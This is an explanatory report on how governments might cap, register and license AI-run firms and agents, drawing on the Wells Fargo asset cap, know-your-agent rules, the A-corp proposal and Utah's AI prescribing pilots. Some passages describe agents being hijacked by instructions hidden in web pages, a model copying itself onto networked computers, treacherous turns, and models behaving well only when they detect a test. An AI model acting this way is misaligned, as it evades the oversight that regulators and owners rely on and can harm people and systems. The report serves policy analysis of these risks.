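Two US laws still in force appear to stop any bank from becoming too large. Under the text the Federal Reserve publishes, the first, from 1994, bars the Fed from approving a banking group's application to buy a bank in another state if the group would then hold more than 10% of all insured US deposits. ILSR's *Market Share Cap* reproduces the matching rule for banks that merge across state lines.

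The other law dates from 2010 and concerns liabilities, roughly what a firm owes. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, a financial company "may not merge or consolidate with" or take over another company if its liabilities would then exceed 10% of the total for all financial companies. For a US bank, liabilities are defined as its risk-weighted assets minus its capital.

Both limits apply only when a bank buys or merges with another company. A bank with 9% of deposits can grow to 15% by attracting new customers, and neither law requires it to turn customers away or sell branches, though it loses the right to make most acquisitions. The Fed's detailed rules on the liabilities limit, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 251—Concentration Limit (Regulation XX)* (2014), forbid a company to organise its business to evade the limit, but growing without acquisitions does not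 count as evasion.

The limit on bank acquisitions also has exceptions for failing banks. JPMorgan Chase already held more than 10% of US deposits in 2023, but it could buy First Republic because that bank had collapsed. A regulator trying to contain a crisis may have few other buyers, so it may let a very large firm grow larger despite the limit.

### The Wells Fargo asset cap

In 2016 it emerged that Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. After further scandals, the Fed concluded that the bank had pursued growth without building adequate controls, and in February 2018 it barred the bank from growing until it fixed them.

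The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) capped Wells Fargo's total consolidated assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. Subsidiaries counted, so the bank could not make room by moving loans into one of them. The Fed compared the cap with the bank's average assets over the current and previous quarters, so the bank could briefly exceed the cap if it had been far enough below it earlier. The Fed took the figures from a form that the bank already filed every quarter. The cap covered growth from any source, including mergers, new deposits and retained profits.

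The Fed needed no new law because it could use its existing power to correct unsafe practices at banks. The order was formally a settlement, and the bank's directors waived their right to challenge it in court. The cap did not restrict the bank's products. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank could continue to accept deposits and make loans.

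Before the Fed would lift the cap, Wells Fargo had to write plans for better oversight and risk management that the Fed found acceptable, carry them out, and pass a review by outside experts. The order set a September 2018 deadline for the review. Levitt reports in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* that executives expected to finish in about a year, and that Fed insiders did not foresee a long restriction either. But the bank kept discovering new problems, such as a mound of unopened deposit bags that a manager found in a branch closet. The bank and the Fed also spent months agreeing on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a remedy.

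Wells Fargo stayed under its asset cap while its rivals grew. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, by the trade publication Risk.net, found that other large US banks increased their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8% from the end of 2017 to early 2025, while Wells Fargo's barely changed. Levitt puts the bank's missed profits at about $36 billion. That estimate assumes that the bank would otherwise have grown as fast as its main competitors, which is optimistic because its scandals had driven customers away. Most of the cost came late, as InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* reported an estimate of only $4 billion in August 2020. The cap did not always restrict the bank's growth. More than five years after the order, its chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said in Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually* that weak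 demand for loans and the trend in deposits meant that the cap was "not a material limitation" at the time.

Wells Fargo made room under its asset cap for its most valuable business by giving up less valuable business. *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order* reports that it pushed out $15 billion of deposits from other financial institutions in early 2018. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor who studied the cap, told Muccigrosso (2025), in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*, that the bank lost 2.2% of all US bank deposits because of it, and that many of these went to regional banks. The bank kept households and gave up large corporate customers. Its assets also became riskier. According to *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*, risk-weighted assets rose from 64.6% to 65.8% of its total assets during 2018, while the ratio fell at other large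 banks. The change was small, but an asset cap gives a bank a reason to earn more from each dollar it is allowed to hold.

The cap came under the most pressure during the pandemic. In April 2020 the US government began lending hundreds of billions of dollars to small businesses through banks, and Wells Fargo said the cap limited it to arranging $10 billion of these loans. The Federal Reserve (2020) agreed not to count the loans towards the cap if the bank gave up its gains from them. When the programme's first $349 billion ran out days later, Wells Fargo had arranged about $120 million.

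The Federal Reserve lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap on 3 June 2025 because the bank had met the conditions (Federal Reserve, 2025). By then the bank was spending about $2 billion a year on risk and control, and 150 of its top 220 executives were new, according to Banking Dive. It started growing again immediately, and its assets rose 11% from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Grew Assets by 11% After Fed Lifted Asset Cap*).

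The Fed's cap on Wells Fargo shows that a government can stop one of the world's largest companies from growing for seven years, even while its competitors expand. But the Fed had unusual advantages. It already supervised Wells Fargo closely and received its accounts in a standard form, and the bank could not leave the country without abandoning most of its customers. The cap also punished misconduct and ended once the bank had reformed, which gave the bank a reason to cooperate. A permanent cap on a firm that had done nothing wrong would lack that incentive and would need a new law.

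Regulators imposed another asset cap in 2024, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, limited the US retail banks of Canada's TD Bank to $434 billion in assets after a money-laundering scandal. The cap was still in force in 2026. It does not cover TD's other units, such as its securities business, according to Banking Dive. American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap* reports that TD cut its US assets to $386 billion, partly to make room for more promising lines of business.

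### What to measure in an AI-run firm

An asset cap suits banks because loans, their main business, appear in their accounts as assets. Much of what makes an AI-run firm powerful would not appear there. Accounting rules generally leave out the value of know-how and brands a company has built itself, and a firm that rents its computers and offices may own very little. Such a firm could take over an industry while reporting few assets. The cap would work better on AI-run firms that accumulate land, factories or shares.

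Firms would find it harder to stay under a revenue cap by renting, and tax authorities already collect the figures. But revenue measures sales to outsiders, so a firm that makes its own chips, power and robots, and uses them to make more, would record no revenue from doing so. Ely and Szentes's model, in which machines end up making only machines, describes such an economy. A revenue cap would also hit supermarkets, which sell a great deal at thin margins, long before more profitable firms with lower sales.

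A cap on computing power would limit what the agents run on. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, and cloud companies already meter each customer's use. But software keeps becoming more efficient. If the computation needed to run an agent halved every eight months, as the computation needed for training has, a fixed cap would allow 64 times as much work after four years, so the regulator would have to keep lowering it. The cap would also have to count computation that a firm buys indirectly, because a firm that pays another company for finished designs or legal advice may be using that company's agents.

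Limiting the number of running copies is the nearest equivalent to limiting a firm's staff. It would restrain an ability that no human-run firm has, which is to copy a trained worker at almost no cost. But the number of copies is a poor measure of how much work they can do, because one may work ten times as fast as another. A firm can also start thousands of copies for an hour and then shut them down, so a count at the end of each quarter would miss them. The cap would also encourage firms to use fewer, more capable agents, just as Wells Fargo sought more profit from each dollar of assets under its asset cap.

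A regulator could limit several measures of size at once, so that a firm would breach the cap by exceeding any one limit. India similarly applied its rules to companies with either large assets or a dominant market position. Whatever the measure, the cap would have to count everything under the same control, as the cap on Wells Fargo's consolidated assets did. Otherwise, a firm could stay under the cap by splitting itself up.

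The limit could also be a share of a total, like the 10% limits on banks. It would then rise with the economy instead of becoming outdated, as the state capital limits did. But a firm could still grow fast if the total did. If the combined assets of AI-run firms grew by 50% a year, a firm that held a constant 5% of them would also grow by 50% a year.

A cap on a firm's size, however size is measured, does not limit what its owners do with the profits. A firm grows at the rate *r* × *b*, where *r* is its return and *b* is the share of that return it reinvests. Once it reaches the cap, it has to set *b* to zero, but it can still earn the same return and pay it out to its owners, who can invest the money in another firm.

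### Lost efficiency and dispersed power

The main objection to size caps is that they can punish firms for being cheaper or better than their competitors. Once such a firm reaches the cap, new customers have to buy from a competitor that is worse or more expensive. Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, gives the example of a few American meatpackers that became very large in the late nineteenth century through innovations that made fresh meat cheaper and easier to get. She favours rules on how large firms treat their competitors, because such rules leave firms free to grow by innovating.

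Supporters of caps reply that prices were never the only concern. The price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 during the 1870s, as Standard Oil took over the industry. Lamoreaux shows that the public was still angry about how the company treated its rivals and about its political influence. Standard gave $250,000 to the campaign against the Democratic candidate for president in 1896. When Ohio's attorney general sued the company, a Republican party boss warned him in writing that the case was a great mistake for someone in line for promotion.

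Brandeis made the same argument in *Liggett v. Lee*. He wrote that corporations had become so large that they were "sometimes able to dominate the state", and that 200 of them directly controlled about a quarter of the national wealth. He argued that Florida's citizens were entitled to protect independent shops whether or not they were more efficient than chains, and that the Court should not judge whether this was wise.

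The Wells Fargo case suggests that the efficiency loss can be much smaller than the loss to the firm. Most of the $36 billion was a loss to shareholders, and many of the customers the bank turned away found another bank. The public lost only where nobody else could serve these customers as well or as quickly, which may have happened to some small businesses in April 2020.

The cost of capping an AI-run firm would depend on how far ahead of its rivals it was. If the firm made a product for $10 and its nearest rival spent $10.50, sending customers to the rival would waste 50 cents per item. If the rival spent $20, the waste would be $10. A firm with the larger lead would also gain more power without a cap, so a cap would cost the public most where the argument for it is strongest. A legislature could avoid part of this problem by setting the cap before any firm came near it, when it would cost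 nothing. Some state capital limits began that way, and legislatures raised them once large companies wanted more capital.

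## Can every AI agent be tied to a known owner?

A size cap or a tax on AI-run firms works only if the authorities know who controls each AI agent. Banks already have to find out who is behind an account. Several scholars and officials want similar "know-your-agent" rules, which would make banks, platforms and other businesses check who is behind an agent and what it may do. The technology for these checks exists, but the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union do not yet require them for agents in general. The bank rules on which they would be modeled also have a poor record of identifying people who want to hide.

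### How banks check their customers

Governments make banks check their customers mainly to stop criminals from disguising where their money came from. Most countries follow standards set by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, and the US rules are typical.

A bank identifies a new customer by collecting a name, an address, an identification number and, for a person, a date of birth. It then verifies these details, for example against a passport or a company register. If the customer is a company, the bank must also look for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. US banks ask the company to name everyone who owns 25% or more of it and one person who runs it, such as the chief executive.

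Once the account is open, the bank monitors it for payments that do not fit the customer. A corner shop that suddenly receives $2 million from abroad will set off an alert. If the bank's staff cannot find an innocent explanation, they report the payment to the government, usually within 30 days, and are not allowed to tell the customer.

### Where the checks fail for agents

The first difficulty is identifying an agent, because it is neither a person nor a company. Payments specialists at a June meeting, summarised in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), pointed out that an agent may exist only briefly and that software can create millions of digital wallets in seconds. A bank could instead identify the person or company behind the agent, but it would then need proof that the agent acts for them.

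One proposal at the meeting was for the human to give the agent a digitally signed credential, which the agent would show whenever it paid for something. This would work even for an agent that runs for only a few seconds, but not for one that shows no credential. The consultant Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that some agents will work through a customer's own browser or phone, and that a business may be unable to tell them from the customer.

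Existing verification rules also assume that the user is human. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, explains that UK and EU payment companies must apply "strong customer authentication" when a user initiates an electronic payment. This usually means two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. If the customer gives both to an agent, the check can no longer confirm that the customer is the one initiating the payment.

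An agent cannot own anything, so its money must belong to someone else, which seems to make the beneficial owner easier to find. But the rule that banks must identify this owner is based on the assumption that the people who own or run a company decide what it does. The chief executive of an AI-run firm could satisfy the bank while approving very little of what the agents do. The bank would know whom to hold responsible, but not who or what was making the decisions.

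Monitoring is probably the worst fit for agents. Banks have tuned their software to human habits, so a hundred small payments at three in the morning suggest a stolen card, even though they may be routine for an agent. The specialists at the June meeting knew of no satisfactory solution. Hijacking makes the problem harder, since an instruction hidden in a web page could make thousands of agents misdirect payments at once, all with valid credentials.

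A report to the authorities can still lead investigators to the account holder. But if the report arrives weeks later, the agent may no longer exist, and nobody may be able to find out what it was told to do.

### The A-corp proposal

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) divides the problem into "thin" identity, which means knowing which human is behind an act, and "thick" identity, which means knowing which AI agent is acting. An agent here means a stable unit with coherent goals.

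In one hypothetical case, someone asks an AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these AIs had connected to a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which AI was responsible or whose instructions it was following.

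With thin identity, a plaintiff would at least know whom to sue. Arbel and colleagues think this is not enough, because owners often cannot foresee or monitor what their agents do. When a shop employee commits a murder, the law punishes the employee, not just the shop. They argue that penalties could work on agents, even if agents feel nothing, because an agent that loses its money is less able to reach its goal. But the penalty has to fall on the right agent, and nobody has a reliable way to count AIs that share a model but have different instructions and memories.

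Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that identified humans own and AIs run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, sign contracts and be sued. The owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could hold them personally liable if, for example, they had ordered the wrongdoing or left the A-corp with too little capital.

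An A-corp would act only through a digital certificate. Its managing AI would hold a secret key and use it to sign contracts and payments, and anyone could check the signature without learning the key. The manager could also issue limited tokens to other AIs. For example, one token could let an AI read network settings but not change them, and another could let an AI spend up to $100. Investigators could trace each token back to the A-corp and its owners. If the signature was valid, the A-corp would be responsible and could not argue that a subordinate had exceeded its authority.

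With a public registry, outsiders could look up each A-corp's owners, its public keys and what each of its agents may do. An entry might allow an agent to trade one type of asset in one market, for up to $10,000, until a certain date. A bank could check the entry in a fraction of a second and reject any larger payment, as it would a card payment above the credit limit. Web browsers already verify websites in a similar way billions of times a day.

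The A-corp would set these spending limits for its own agents, and it could keep growing while every agent stayed within its limit. But a government could use the same registry to impose its own limits.

The registry would not reveal which AIs share a goal. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge without anyone having to work out which ones do. The A-corp would own the computing power and other resources that AIs need. A manager that gave full control to an AI with different goals could lose everything, with no right to sue. It would therefore share full control only with AIs whose goals it trusted, and give the rest tokens with narrow permissions. A-corps that got this wrong would run out of money, so the survivors would each behave like a single agent.

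Nobody has tested this prediction, and an A-corp with confused goals could do a lot of harm before it went bankrupt. The same process would favour A-corps that guard and accumulate resources, and this behaviour could lead to unlimited growth. However, the registry would show regulators which A-corps existed and who owned them.

### Why registration would have to be compulsory

Many businesses would prefer to deal with a registered A-corp, because they could sue it if something went wrong. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why this would not be enough:

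- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it.
- Some agents will present false credentials.
- Some of the businesses and people they deal with, such as money launderers, want the other side to be anonymous.
- Others will not check, because checking costs money and they would rather not know.

One proposal would require agents that take economically significant actions to register and show their credentials, and would require businesses to check those credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm. Unregistered agents would lose access to banks and payment networks. A narrower version would cover only certain areas, such as finance, health care, critical infrastructure and driving.

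People acting for themselves would face no new checks, which leaves a gap because a business can demand a credential only if it knows it is dealing with an agent. Loosemore argues that it often will not know. Checking every human customer as well would close the gap but considerably reduce privacy. Loosemore suggests that businesses also limit the action itself, whoever is behind it, with spending caps, fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo mistakes. These measures would reduce the damage but would not identify the owner.

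### Treacherous turns and AI oligarchy

One objection to A-corps is that they would give dangerous AIs property. An AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, but less visibly. An A-corp would give it a lawful way to pursue its goals, so it would gain less by rebelling, and courts could seize the A-corp's assets. Other A-corps that profited from a stable legal order would also have a reason to help stop an AI that rebelled.

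Another objection is that A-corps could control much of the economy. Proponents answer that the gains from automation will go to someone in any case, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical sectors, or let them grow only as they built a record of trustworthiness.

These replies depend on A-corps staying fairly small. The threat of seizure works only while courts are stronger than the A-corp, and A-corps can restrain one another only if none has outgrown the rest. Voters may also find it hard to restrict firms their economy depends on. So A-corps need a separate limit on growth.

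Owners might provide part of that limit. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's could take all the A-corp's assets as dividends and close it down. But they add that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to let its AIs spend some of the money on their own goals.

### Registering every agent

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a register of individual agents. They compare it with the registration of companies, vehicles and ships, which ensures that someone can be held responsible for accidents but does not prevent them. Every agent that does anything of consequence would have an entry linking it to an identified person or company and to machine-readable contracts that define its authority. Before the agent acted, software on each side of the deal would check the action against those contracts, then allow it, refuse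 it or refer it to a human.

An A-corp could run thousands of agents and would own property itself. Blycha and colleagues would instead register each agent separately, including short-lived helpers, and treat it as a kind of property for which the person or company behind it is responsible. Their scheme therefore covers thin identity in more detail but does not try to establish which agents share a goal. It would suit a cap on the number of running copies, because the register could show how many agents each owner had, but it would need far more entries than a register of A-corps.

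Some proponents of registration want it to start before agents are widespread. They cite a test by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself onto all eight computers in a network in four out of five trials, although the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. Registration would not stop such a model from taking over a computer, but businesses that checked the register would not buy its work or sell it computing power. The limits on unregistered agents would grow as more businesses checked.

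The scheme is still largely a design. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the economic effect of registration. A private company, Nooriam, currently maintains the technical protocols.

A proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach relies more on rewards. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier, and fuller registration would give whoever deploys it some legal protection in return for more information. That protection should appeal to businesses that expect to be sued, but it would be of little use to an owner who plans to disappear.

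### What the law requires now

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union do not yet impose a general duty to register AI agents. In 2025, Hadfield and Koh wrote that the infrastructure for identifying and registering agents was missing, and most of the official work since then has been guidance and consultations.

Some binding rules apply to agents indirectly. Banks must still identify the person or company that holds an account, and strong customer authentication rules still cover electronic payments. California forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but the operator does not have to reveal who owns the bot. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to register. Blycha and colleagues point out that most agents probably fall outside that requirement, and that the register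 does not control what a system does once it is in use.

British regulators have moved towards new rules but have not adopted any. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider whether payments by AI agents require a change in regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026). The Treasury published its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) in July. Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2026) reports that the proposal on agent payments covers authentication standards and liability, and is more detailed than other parts of the document. The Treasury also called a "trust framework" for agent payments a high priority, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. On 16 November the heads of four regulators told ministers in a letter that existing law already applies to personal AI agents and that firms should approach regulators before launching them, according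 to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*.

The United States is at a similar stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards are generally voluntary, has begun an initiative on agents. According to PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent*, its premise is that people cannot trust an economy of agents without standards for who the agents are and what they may do. In June, PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) relayed a report that Senator Mark Warner was preparing a bill to regulate agents.

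In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) of the International Monetary Fund ask regulators to consider requiring verifiable identities that link financial bots to legal entities. This is their own view, not IMF policy. They also mention Singapore's voluntary model governance framework for agents, published in January 2026.

Companies have moved faster than governments. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists launches by Visa, Stripe, American Express and UnionPay in March and April 2026 alone. Gordon's *'Know your agent'* (2026) describes banks and card networks as racing to verify who or what is spending money. But the companies' standards serve commercial purposes, and some provide less than a regulator would need. For example, World and Coinbase offer an identity system for "human-backed agents". World's technology is designed to prove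 that someone is a unique human without identifying them, so it could show that a human is behind an agent but not who that human is.

The specialists at Clifford Chance's meeting expected merchants to decide in practice which agents could trade, probably by demanding a certificate like the one the card industry uses for data security. Few merchants would then deal with uncertified agents. This could work without any new law, but it would give power to whoever issued the certificates. France's competition authority has a similar worry about agents that become hubs for online trade. Demand for agent payments is also uncertain. Use of x402, one of four competing payment standards, has fallen after an early surge, and OpenAI has withdrawn its instant checkout pilot.

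### How well ownership checks have worked

The best evidence on whether businesses follow identity rules comes from an experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails asking for help in setting up a company confidentially. The emails went to about 3,700 firms, in 182 countries, that set up companies for clients. International standards required these firms to establish who the client was.

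In 48% of their replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The researchers also varied the emails at random. Mentioning the rules, or the penalties for breaking them, did not make firms more likely to comply. Offering to pay extra for secrecy made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms were more cautious when the client's profile suggested a link to terrorism, but some still offered an anonymous company.

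The experiment is more than a decade old. The researchers never completed a purchase, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The firms the experiment tested create companies and often face less supervision than banks. But a registry of agents would depend on similar firms if it relied on private businesses to confirm who owned each A-corp.

Authorities also appear to intercept very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized or froze less than 1% of it, and probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that authorities recover less than 0.1% of criminal finances under anti-money-laundering rules, and that complying with those rules costs over a hundred times the amount recovered.

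All these figures rest on guesses about how much criminal money there is. They also leave out crimes that the rules deterred and cases that investigators solved using bank records. A regulator of AI-run firms would mostly want those records and have less need to seize money. Even so, the estimates suggest that determined people can usually get round the checks.

Automatic checks would remove some of the weaknesses the experiment exposed, because software that verifies signatures does so every time and can't be paid extra to skip the check. But someone still has to link the first key to a real person. If an owner pays a stranger to register in their place, every later check will confirm the stranger's name instead of the owner's.

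The United States has recently made such arrangements easier to hide. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024, and the agency expected about 32 million companies to be covered in the first year. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company created in the United States, so only certain foreign companies must still report. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware and Wyoming do not require the founders of a limited liability company to name its owners. Banks still ask about owners when a company opens an account, but investigators can no longer rely on a national register to check the answers. An A-corp registry would therefore have to find the humans behind any company listed as an owner, because the Treasury has largely stopped doing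 so for American companies.

A large AI-run firm that trades openly has little reason to hide its owners, and it would need bank accounts, land and data centres that are hard to get anonymously. A size cap, or a tax that rises steeply with size, would give it a reason to hide them, because the owners could gain by registering parts of the business under other people's names.

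## Should AI agents need a licence to operate?

Registering an agent lets the authorities know who is behind it, and anyone who supplies the right details can register one. A licence is permission that a regulator can refuse or take away. For example, a number plate identifies a car's owner, but the driver still needs a licence, which a court can suspend.

Regulators could require three kinds of licence. A developer would need a model licence to release a new AI model. An agent would need a licence for a particular line of work, such as prescribing drugs or trading shares. An AI-run firm would need a growth licence to expand beyond a set size. Only the growth licence would limit size directly. One approved model could still run ten thousand businesses, and an agent licensed to trade shares could still trade for an ever larger fund.

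### Licensing agents for a line of work

Hadfield and Koh suggest that markets may need a digital version of occupational licensing, which requires doctors and lawyers to qualify before they can work. Contracts do not control unpredictable agents well, and interactions among many agents are hard to predict. Governments might therefore set minimum training and testing standards for agents in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure. They might also confine agents to approved platforms, where others can monitor them.

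Hadfield and Koh leave open who should do the licensing, how the standards should change as agents improve, and whether some agents are too dangerous to license at all. In 2023, Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed one answer to the first question. Governments would set the required results and license private companies to do the inspecting. This would bring in expertise that governments lack, but inspectors who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis.

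### Utah's prescribing pilots

The closest thing to a working example is in Utah, where Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in October 2026. Its AI issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The state has agreed to relax parts of its licensing law for this one service, rather than give the AI a medical licence.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may use this relief only for the services in its proposal, and any change needs a signed amendment. Nolla therefore can't expand from acne to antidepressants without an amendment, even if its software could handle both. It also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

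The AI can choose only from a list of preapproved treatments that go on the skin, and it does not treat severe acne. Oversight loosens in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

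These stages also affect how fast Nolla can grow. As long as a physician has to approve every prescription, the company can take on only as many patients as its physicians have time for. Once physicians check only a sample of prescriptions, each additional patient costs the company little more than the computing.

The early stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. Suppose the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 200. The chance of no such mistake among the first 100 patients is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. After 500 patients it falls to about 8%, so physicians would probably have seen at least one. But if the rate were one in 10,000, they would have a 95% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. That much testing may be enough for an AI that prescribes acne cream, but not for an agent that runs a power grid.

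An earlier pilot has moved slowly. Since January 2026 Utah has let an AI from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Physicians were to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a practitioner was still authorising every request in November. In early data from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other and its errors tended towards caution, but the state removed one drug from the list.

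A third company, Legion, has a similar agreement for renewals. Legion's AI must hand a patient over to a human clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

Doctors have objected to the Doctronic pilot. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, and argued that renewing a prescription requires reassessing the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the safeguards and promised the board a larger role.

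In November the state published a draft law for such systems. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that an AI that prescribes without "meaningful review" could operate only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's. Checking a sample of prescriptions, or checking a prescription after the patient has it, would not count as meaningful review. Nolla's AI could therefore never earn permanent permission to work this way, however good its record. The draft has no bill number yet, and the legislature will not consider it before 2027. Utah also can't waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the app might count as a medical device, which could need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

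### What licensing has done for human workers

*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) quotes the physician Eric Bressman, who thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He and other experts want such systems to meet standards comparable to those for doctors. Research on human workers suggests that licensing reliably raises prices but only sometimes improves quality.

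In 2015 the White House reviewed 12 studies of how licensing affects quality and found that stricter licensing had improved quality in only two. Chiara Farronato and colleagues (2020) studied a website where Americans hire people for home repairs. Reviews and prices influenced customers' choices far more than licences did, and states with stricter rules had higher prices but no more satisfied customers. The clearest success dates from about a century ago, when US states and cities began to require licences for midwives. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that deaths among mothers fell by around 7% when these rules came in.

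The case for licensing AI agents is strongest where mistakes can kill and customers cannot judge quality for themselves, such as when agents treat patients or manage a water supply. It is weaker for agents that sell snacks.

Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016) studied a restriction much like the one Utah is relaxing. Some US states let nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) prescribe drugs without a doctor's supervision. In states that did not allow this, a routine check-up for a child cost 3% to 16% more, and the researchers found no reduction in infant deaths or malpractice insurance costs.

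Licences also keep people out. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung estimated in 2019 that licensing reduces the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27%. Existing workers benefit, and they often run the licensing boards. Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board when it ordered cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board can break antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. Utah's medical board may be right about the risks of AI renewals, but its members also belong to the profession that the AI would compete with.

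Licensing could defeat its purpose by protecting large AI-run firms from new competitors. A hospital that wants twice as many doctors has to find twice as many people with licences, which slows its growth, but an AI-run firm could get one agent approved and then run a million copies of it. The cost of approval would be a serious obstacle for a newcomer but a minor one for a large firm that wanted to expand. With fewer competitors, the licensed firm could also charge more. If that raised its return from 10% to 12% a year and it reinvested everything, it would be about 70% larger after 30 years than without the licensing rule.

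### Testing a system that keeps changing

A doctor is much the same a few months after passing a licensing exam, but an AI agent can change overnight if its developer replaces the underlying model. It also changes whenever its instructions, tools or stored memories do. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released three months apart. Accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% in the earlier version to 51% in the later one.

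A regulator could approve one fixed version and require a new test after every change, but this would delay repairs as well as risky updates. Utah's draft law would at least require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they were running. As a compromise, the FDA lets medical device manufacturers submit a plan for future changes with their application. If the FDA approves the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. This suits changes that the manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining a scanner's software on more images, but not a general-purpose agent, which may pick up abilities that its developer never planned.

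A test result from one place may also not apply in another. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference that nobody knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Even software that met an agreed figure in testing might fall short in use. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals were already using. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

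Agents may also recognise a test and behave well only while regulators are testing them. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real use, though not quite as well as people could. Checks on a random sample of real work, like Utah's weekly reviews, are harder to game because the agent can't tell which cases a physician will look at.

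### Licensing models before release

No US law requires a licence to release an AI model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the order asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and states that it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the president could not have created one without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress.

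Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Both models returned on 1 July. While they were unavailable, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to users vetted by the government. OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

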